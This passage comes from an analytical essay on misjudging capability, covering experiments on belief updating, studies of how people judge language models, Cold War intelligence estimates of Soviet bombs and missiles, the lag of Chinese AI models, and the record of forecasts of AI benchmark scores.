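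Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 paper had already dealt with a pull towards the average by using medians and by matching the correct answers in its second study. The matching answers the suggestion that people shift their answers towards 50%, because the correct answers in that study were all close to 50% and the pattern still appeared. But it doesn't answer the suggestion about typical values, because someone who took every q and d to be about average would also have produced the second study's results.

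The learning study is stronger evidence against that objection. Each participant saw only one q and one d, so the session gave them no range of values to average, and they still showed the pattern. The study cannot rule out that they brought a sense of what is typical from outside the laboratory. It is therefore much better established that people respond too similarly to evidence of very different value than why they do. They may neglect the conditions, or they may assume the conditions are ordinary.

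### Judging a language model from one answer

In the urn experiments, researchers tell participants how strong the evidence from each ball is, but a person trying out an AI system has to judge this alone. For example, someone who sees a language model answer a chemistry question must decide what that implies about its ability in biology or arithmetic.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. Each participant then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise the estimate. The researchers did not name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks and covered subjects including mathematics, law, literature and logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements,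 at first using random pairs of questions. Most of those pairs changed nobody's estimate, so they then concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it.

People's revisions followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on these judgements, could predict from the two questions whether a person would revise. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that failures influence people more than successes. In one example, a correct answer to an easy question about colour barely raised people's confidence that a hard chemistry question would be answered correctly, but a wrong answer reduced it.

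Predicting how a person will do on one question from their answer to another is sensible, since anyone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one. It is less reliable for a language model, because questions that are hard for people may be easy for the model, and vice versa. Llama-2 70B, an openly available model of the time, correctly worked out how much of their income consumers would spend, and people who saw this became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic question wrong. The same reasoning can also make people underestimate a model, when it fails at something they find trivial and they wrongly assume it can't do harder work.

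Vafa and colleagues then asked which models people would judge best. They scored each judgement as

score = yb + w(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the importance of avoiding wrong answers. With w = 1, a person should rely on the model whenever b is above 50%. With w = 99, the person should require 99%. Adjusted to run from 0 to 1, the score was highest for GPT-4, at 0.569, when the threshold was 50%. At 99%, GPT-4 came last of eight models with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392.

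Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse because people trust it with too much. The mechanism is plausible, but the numbers are only weak evidence for it. The gap between first and last place is 0.013, the calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and it relied on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs rather than on the beliefs of people who had seen those models' answers.

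They also compared judgements of models with judgements of people, using 585 pairs of questions on school chemistry and logical deduction. Participants predicted other people's answers more accurately than models' answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises this as people judging humans well and language models poorly, which is a broad claim to base on two kinds of question. It also reports that Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found people projecting human ideas of difficulty onto a language model, which supports the same view. All these results concern models from 2024 or earlier, and people may have since learned where models tend to fail.

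### Reputation across tasks and systems

A system's record in one task can also affect what people expect of it in the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants make 30 decisions each with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, and its accuracy in each task was fixed. Participants estimated its accuracy and decided each time whether to accept its output.

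Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers describe this as anchoring and expected a rational user to start afresh. That expectation is too strict, because skill at grammar is some reason to expect skill at planning. Part of the carry-over may therefore be justified rather than anchoring.

Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule required. The correct rate depends on how firmly a person holds the starting belief, which can be expressed as a number of imaginary past trials. Someone who starts at 50% with the equivalent of two past trials should move to 67% after one success, while someone with ten should move only to 55%. A person who revises slowly may therefore be conservative, or may have started with more confidence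 in the estimate than the researchers assumed.

One system's reputation can also affect how people judge others. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and others in which people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. A similar effect may have lowered estimates of AlphaGo, whose predecessors had been weak. Biswas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a few visible errors reduced trust in an algorithm by more than Bayes' rule would justify. So people can be slow to revise estimates in general and still overreact to a conspicuous failure.

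### How far AI releases resemble the urns

After a surprising AI result, as after a blue ball, assessors have to judge whether conditions have changed or the old conditions produced an unusual result. Here d is how many times more likely the result would be if progress had sped up than if it had not, and q is the chance of a speedup between one release and the next. Both vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon is striking, but its interval is very wide and it could easily have occurred at either pace, so its d is not far above 1. A clean improvement on many independent tests would have a much higher d. If assessors behave like the participants, they will overreact to results like the time horizon and underreact to improvements across many tests.

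One large difference is that AI assessors aren't shown q and d and must estimate both. When they know little, they can reasonably use typical values. An assessor who does this may give the same answers as a participant who ignored the values on the screen, without making the same mistake. The experiments therefore can't show that any particular AI forecast was biased.

The urn also changes at most once, between two known states, while AI systems improve repeatedly and by differing amounts. An assessor usually needs to know how much has changed as well as whether anything has. This difference may not affect the psychology much, since Li and colleagues report that Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen found system neglect in a series of numbers that changed continuously. Participants in the learning study found out after every round when the urn had changed and still improved only slightly, whereas people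 who follow AI may wait months to learn whether a jump was real, if they ever do.

Balls are also drawn at random and independently, while developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a test result has a 90% chance of looking impressive if progress has sped up and a 10% chance if it hasn't, so that d is 9. If a company runs three such tests and publishes only the best result, that result will look impressive 99.9% of the time if progress has sped up and 27% of the time if it hasn't, so its d is only 3.7. Keeping strong models private has the opposite effect. Several scores for one model may also depend on the same improvement, and an assessor who multiplies the odds by d for each score will count that improvement several times.

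## Governments judging a rival: the Soviet bomb, the missile gap and Chinese AI models

AI developers choose which results to publish, and states choose what to reveal about their weapons. The Soviet Union hid its work on the atomic bomb, and American analysts predicted that its first bomb would come almost four years later than it did. A decade later, it boasted about its long-range missiles, and the analysts predicted that it would have far more of them than it did. Unlike those analysts, people assessing Chinese AI models can download many of them and test them, but they still disagree about how far behind the models are.

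### The first Soviet atomic bomb

After the Second World War, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to judge how long the United States would remain the only country with an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its estimates. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, but warned that such projections were "at best educated guesswork". In December 1947 it considered a Soviet bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman in a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (CIA, 1948), that the earliest "remotely possible" date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. A joint committee of the intelligence agencies gave the same two dates on 1 July 1949.

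The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb eight weeks later, on 29 August 1949, in Kazakhstan. According to Burr (2009), the Americans found out when a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris in its filters on 3 September. This set off the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report on 9 September that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis (Burr, 2019). Truman announced the test on 23 September.

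Yet on 20 September, according to Burr, the CIA's analysts produced a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. That same day, Vannevar Bush and other scientific advisers wrote to the Air Force about the detection. Steury, however, says the 1953 date last appeared on 24 August, five days before the test. If Burr is right, the analysts probably kept that date because they had not seen the new evidence. Burr describes them as cut off from scientific intelligence, and the Air Force ran the detection programme in great secrecy.

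The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) corrected the July estimate on 25 October. It compares the explosion with the earliest date in that estimate, mid-1950, and omits the most probable date, mid-1953. Hillenkoetter had made the same comparison a week earlier, when he told a congressional committee that the CIA had made an "error of a few months". The test came about ten months before the earliest date but three years and ten months before the most probable one. After the committee's chairman read out the 1953 date, one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

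### The assumptions behind 1953

Soviet security left the analysts with little direct evidence. They relied on the American project for a timetable, and they assumed that a shortage of uranium and Western export controls would slow the Soviets down. Steury quotes a report of June 1947 that shows how they used the timetable. Their reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. The Soviets have at most a small pilot reactor.
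2. The Americans reached that stage in December 1942 and exploded their first bomb in July 1945, 31 months later.
3. If the Soviets now work as fast as the Americans did, they will have a bomb 31 months after June 1947, in January 1950.

The analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit". Steury objects that the American timetable made no allowance for published information, captured German scientists, espionage or the knowledge that a bomb could be built. Those are good reasons not to treat January 1950 as a limit, but as a forecast it was only five months off. The later date came mainly from the other two assumptions.

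The analysts took their figures for Soviet uranium from pre-war geological surveys and didn't know that the Soviets were already mining new deposits in the Urals. But they had evidence that the figures were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Manufacturers can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

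The June 1947 report acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore". The analysts dismissed the calcium evidence rather than question the estimate, although the calcium figures were recent and the surveys behind the estimate were years old. In his 1948 memorandum, Hillenkoetter conceded that previous estimates of the reserves had been too low. He raised his estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might have by 1955, but still thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first one.

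Missing evidence also led the Americans to estimate a later date. In a cover note to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that there was definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. If the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Graphite reactors would avoid that limit, but the Americans had not heard even a rumour of suitable Soviet graphite. Arneson didn't rule them out, and he accepted mid-1950 as a possible date because the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. After the test, the CIA worked out that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948, nine months before his note.

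Espionage explains part of the error. Burr says it saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, which is after the earliest date the CIA thought possible but still about two years or more before the date it thought most probable.

This looks like a plausible case of anchoring. A guess made in 1946 with almost no evidence lasted for three years, and the analysts moved towards the later end of their original range. But they also believed that uranium was scarce, which gave them a reason to expect a late date regardless of the 1946 guess. We can't tell from the documents whether anchoring or the belief about uranium kept the estimate late.

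Estimates diverged after the surprise. Within weeks Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. Keith Brewer of naval intelligence refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded a bomb at all.

### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from the same site. That December the American intelligence agencies issued *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957). They expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype missiles ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could then have 100 a year later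 and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10, between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

These projections rested on four known launches from the new test range, two of which had carried satellites. The representative of the Joint Staff thought the first two launches had also been preparations for the satellites, and that actual missile testing had not yet begun. The agencies had good evidence of Soviet competence, because Soviet crews had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles from an older range since 1953, with few apparent failures. The agencies used this record to judge what the Soviets could build, but had much less evidence for their assumption that the Soviets would build it as fast as possible.

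In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan says that American radar had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests by August 1958. Colonel Lanphier of the missile maker Convair pointed out that a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, and he suspected that the CIA had missed some launches. The CIA searched and found none, and over the following months its staff reluctantly concluded that the projection was wrong. They kept it for the time being because they had no data for a new one.

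In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. This was a bluff, but a CIA paper that June accepted it as fact, partly because earlier Soviet announcements had been true. In 1957 the agencies had noted that Soviet claims of this kind "have generally been based on actual performance or assured capability", and the missile test and the satellites had been real.

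By 1960 the agencies openly disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers, ready to fire, in mid-1961. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists forecasts of 150 by the CIA, 200 by the Air Force and 50 by the Army and Navy. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles, so a high forecast suited it. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, had the opposite interest. Kaplan says that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly for that reason and partly because of Brewer's mistake about the bomb. The low figures were nevertheless the closest to the truth. They rested on different evidence from the bomb estimate, so Brewer's record was a poor guide to their accuracy.

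Self-interest can explain why the forecasts differed, but all of them were too high. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, Cabell (1961), the CIA's acting director, later gave a reason that applies to all three. He explained that the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few and develop a better one. They could have deployed many more. The agencies had judged Soviet ability reasonably well, but they assumed Soviet leaders would deploy as many missiles as they could.

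Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, received only Air Force figures and did not know that other agencies expected 50 Soviet missiles. They had read forecasts of 500, so they thought it cautious to test whether their conclusions about a Soviet attack held for 250 or even 150.

President Eisenhower was better informed and had reason to doubt the missile forecasts. A few years earlier, the same agencies had overestimated the number of Soviet bombers, and in 1958 he had an aide find out why. The aide reported that the analysts had made assumptions about a second bomber factory and production rates that turned out to be false. The agencies had made the missile forecasts in much the same way.

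### What the satellites found

To correct the overestimate, the CIA had to show that a very large country did not have the missiles. High-altitude U-2 aircraft had photographed the test ranges but few of the places where the Soviets might deploy missiles. In August 1960 the first successful CORONA satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By then the CIA was reconsidering its figures, and in June it cut its estimate for mid-1961 to 50–100 launchers. On 6 September Cabell called even that "probably too high".

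Later that month the agencies cut the figure to 10–25 in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors removed the description of the new evidence, but Bird and Bird attribute the change to the satellites and Penkovskiy. Two years later, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), the agencies concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers, at one site.

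| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| CIA, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) |
| All agencies, looking back in 1963 | 4 of the first type |

The agencies believed that their photographs gave good coverage of somewhat more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely. This was enough to reject the old forecast. The sites then under construction seemed to have eight launchers each, so 150 launchers would need about 19 sites. As a rough estimate, photographs of half the likely areas should have shown nine or ten of them. The agencies had found five confirmed or possible sites, some of them unfinished. They could not rule out a few undetected launchers, so they set the upper figure at 25.

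Negative evidence of this kind persuades only people who are willing to say in advance what would count against their view. Kaplan describes intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, who argued that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs of empty fields could not refute.

The new evidence also confirmed one of the old estimates. The State Department text gives 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, essentially the same as the June figure, with most of them within reach of Western Europe. The agencies had seen far more tests of these missiles, which probably explains why they judged them so much better. Cutting every estimate of Soviet strength in response to the missile gap would have made this one too low.

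### Chinese AI models since DeepSeek R1

Before 2025 many Americans thought China was years behind in AI. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1, which the American company OpenAI had released in full the month before. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it.

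A small sum of money caused much of the shock. DeepSeek had given the cost in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model from which it then developed R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The figure covered only the final training of V3, but many readers took it as the cost of building R1, or even of catching up with American companies. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure was also based on a notional rent for the chips, which is much less than the price of buying them. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, though the cost was only one of several reasons investors gave for selling.

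DeepSeek had stated what its figure left out, so unlike Khrushchev it was not bluffing. The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a closer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), writing that his company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. On these figures, DeepSeek had trained its model for less money but also later, when better methods had already reduced costs for everyone. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports restrictions on selling chips to China, so his account calls for some caution.

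The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). The best American model did better on almost all of the 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average to run for similar performance, which doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training a model.

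In May 2026 Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated the gap at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both figures are far below Schmidt's two or three years, but his was a general impression and the later estimates were based on test scores, so comparing them can't show how much ground Chinese developers gained.

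### Why the lag depends on the tests and the models

To calculate a lag, an assessor takes a model's score and finds out when the leading developers first reached it. The number of months depends on how fast the leaders were improving as well as on the gap in ability. For time horizons, the conversion is

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon)

Suppose the leader has a horizon of eight hours and the follower has one of two hours, which puts the leader two doublings ahead. The follower is 14 months behind if horizons double every seven months, but only eight months behind if they double every four, though the gap in ability is the same. The gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A follower that stays four months behind has half the leader's horizon when the doubling time is four months, but only a quarter when the doubling time falls to two.

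The choice of test affects the result in other ways. The lag appears to vanish on a saturated benchmark. If a developer has trained its model for well-known public benchmarks, the lag also looks shorter on them than on private tests. CAISI's results varied by subject, so an average weighted towards software and cyber tasks would have put DeepSeek further behind than one weighted towards subjects where the gap was small. Elicitation also affects the result, because an assessor who has adjusted a harness to American models may underrate a Chinese model that needs different settings.

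R1 shows how much an estimate of a rival's lag can depend on which models are compared. It came about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, but less than seven weeks after the full version on 5 December. On 20 December OpenAI had also announced o3, which scored much higher than o1 but was not available to the public until April 2025. Anyone who compared only released models in January would have thought DeepSeek had almost caught up, although OpenAI already had a clearly better model.

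The lag is generally longer when unreleased models are counted. If a Chinese model matches the best American model released four months ago, and the American company had that model for three months before releasing it, the Chinese company is seven months behind the American company's internal work. Chinese companies may also hold models back, and the correct comparison would subtract that delay. An outside assessor usually knows neither delay. American assessors during the Cold War lacked information mainly about their rival, but an assessor outside the companies may now know less about the best American models than about a Chinese model with public weights.

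## Forecasts of AI test scores and what happened

The American agencies learned how far off their missile forecasts were only when satellites photographed the places where the missiles should have been. Organizers of forecasting tournaments plan the check in advance. They ask for a number and a date, then compare the answers with the result. Several groups have done this for AI test scores. Their forecasters have often underestimated the scores, though less consistently than the best-known cases suggest, and have sometimes greatly overestimated AI's practical effects.

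*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, by June 2022. The actual score was far higher.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The participants forecast the best future scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also forecast the year an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in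 July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
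| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low probability doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, because someone who thinks many different scores possible can't give a high probability to each. Here, though, the three scores were all significantly higher than the forecasters had anticipated. The comparison between the groups is also informative. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, and had a similar advantage on the other questions. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by

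(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65 to 1

But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved after 2022, so anyone who expected slow progress was likely to get all of them wrong. Treated as a single event, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

The experts had no such advantage over the tournament as a whole, where the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but experts in both fields predicted more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on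 hydrogen. The AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it and AI happened to advance quickly.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events that did not occur. The "no change" rule would have failed on MATH, so its success elsewhere is no reason to use it for AI. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule.

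### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five AI benchmarks at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually no more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This made them a good group for testing whether even people who expect very fast progress underestimate it.

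OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and o3 raised the highest known scores on some of the tests. The last column below gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result. About two-fifths of respondents, or slightly fewer, gave usable ranges.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
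|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

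On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a standard set by human experts. Gemini 3 Pro scored the 1.13 on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them, which would mean the forecast was too low. Some respondents guessed too high, predicting scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the seven problems.

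Epoch AI judged the median forecasts mostly right, except on Cybench. It made that judgement when it believed the OSWorld result was 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. With the correction, the OSWorld forecast was 12.6 points too low, so two medians were close, two were too low and one was too high. The SWE-bench error looks small in percentage points because the scores are near the top of the scale. The forecast of 88% implied failure on 12% of the tasks, but the best model failed on 19.1%, or 1.6 times as many. On OSWorld, the best model failed on about two-thirds as many tasks as forecasters expected. The two errors were about the same size, in opposite directions, when measured by the ratio of actual to expected failures.

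Epoch AI looked for the reasons in the comments of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. On Cybench, some had not extended the existing trend and just thought the test was hard. Others were also predicting what companies would publish. They expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, which could suggest that a model was dangerous and bring more scrutiny. Forecasters who overestimated the SWE-bench score argued that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies trained specifically for it, and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI agreed with all these arguments and was puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%, since the models it had run had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. Faulty tasks may have held scores down, though Epoch AI doubted it.

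The ranges were better than the intuitive ones that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, which were far too narrow. For three of the five tests, slightly more than 80% of the ranges contained the result. This is good evidence that many respondents knew how uncertain they were, though those who gave a range may have thought harder than those who didn't.

### Whether old starting figures moved the forecasts

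The survey gave respondents a recent figure for each question, and some of these figures were outdated. The SWE-bench figure was initially 55%, from an Amazon coding agent. AI Digest updated it several weeks later, after o3 had scored 71.7%. Epoch AI found that some people who predicted slow progress had reasoned from the lower figure. The outdated figure probably lowered their forecasts, but the overall median was still too high, and without that figure it would probably have been even higher.

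o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while people were still submitting forecasts, so the forecasts made before and after it can be compared. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median of 40% was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out. Later respondents may have overreacted slightly to o3, or they may have been different sorts of people from the earlier ones. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the results had expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and thinks in hindsight that o3 influenced him too much.

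The 24% was also a problem because it came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas the final result came from Epoch AI's, on which o3's highest score was 18.7%. Someone who started at 24% and predicted 40% expected a gain of 16 points, but the gain on Epoch AI's tests was 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. A forecaster could therefore underestimate the year's progress by more than a quarter and still make an almost perfect forecast, because the starting figure was too high by nearly the same number of points.

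Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. AI Digest gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI and was too low. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

How much the old figure contributed depends on how people used it. If they multiplied it by a growth factor, the median respondent chose 16 / 4.7, or 3.4. The same factor applied to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, so the old figure would account for about 40% of the shortfall. But respondents who noticed that the figure dated from August should have allowed for 16 months of growth:

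3.4^(12/16) ≈ 2.5 times a year

$6.4 billion × 2.5 = $16 billion

The old figure would have made no difference for them. Epoch AI thinks the growth rate was the larger error. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8 times.

None of this establishes anchoring in the strict sense, because the old figures were relevant and AI Digest did not show different figures to randomly chosen groups.

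### Forecasts that went out of date within weeks

Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score that any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. Because the forecasts were for the best score by any model, the 2026 result can't be lower than 33%, whatever later models score on newer problems.

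A reader commenting on the institute's post concluded that the jump was smaller than the scores of individual models suggest. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one of the set's 15 problems, a score of 6.7%, but between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so by the commenter's count the frontier had advanced from three problems to five.

With so few problems, chance matters too. Suppose a model can solve problems of this kind 14% of the time, as the median expert predicted for the best model. Its chance of solving at least five out of 15 is

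1 − Σ C(15, k) × 0.14^k × 0.86^(15−k), summed over k = 0 to 4, ≈ 5%

That is unlikely for one model, but the question was about the best result from many models. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would reach 33% is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real models tend to succeed on the same problems, so the true chance would be lower. The experts probably still underestimated the models, but part of their error may have come from forecasting the ability of a typical leading model instead of the highest of many noisy scores.

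A later LEAP forecast had almost come true before the survey closed. On 20 April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the baseline as 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

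The forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings, and 8.4 months of the year remained. With a four-month doubling time, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. The experts may have deliberately chosen the slower rate, or they may have thought in hours rather than doublings.

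The starting figure mattered as much as the rate. Someone who started from the Mythos preview's 3.1 hours and kept the experts' own seven-month doubling time would have predicted about 6.6 hours by the end of December, nearly twice the median forecast. METR's estimates are noisy, and one unusually high score can make the baseline too high. Even so, the experts' longer forecast looks cautious. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028, but at the seven-month rate the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to eight by early 2027.

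LEAP also asked when AI systems would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested AI had reached parity, which is still short of overtaking them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with what superforecasters did in a single exercise in 2024. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

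Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids that problem by having people and programs answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus's ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20.03 points. On this evidence, the superforecasters' date of 2028 could be about right or somewhat late, and the public's date of 2033 looks much too late.

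### The virology test and the trial with novices

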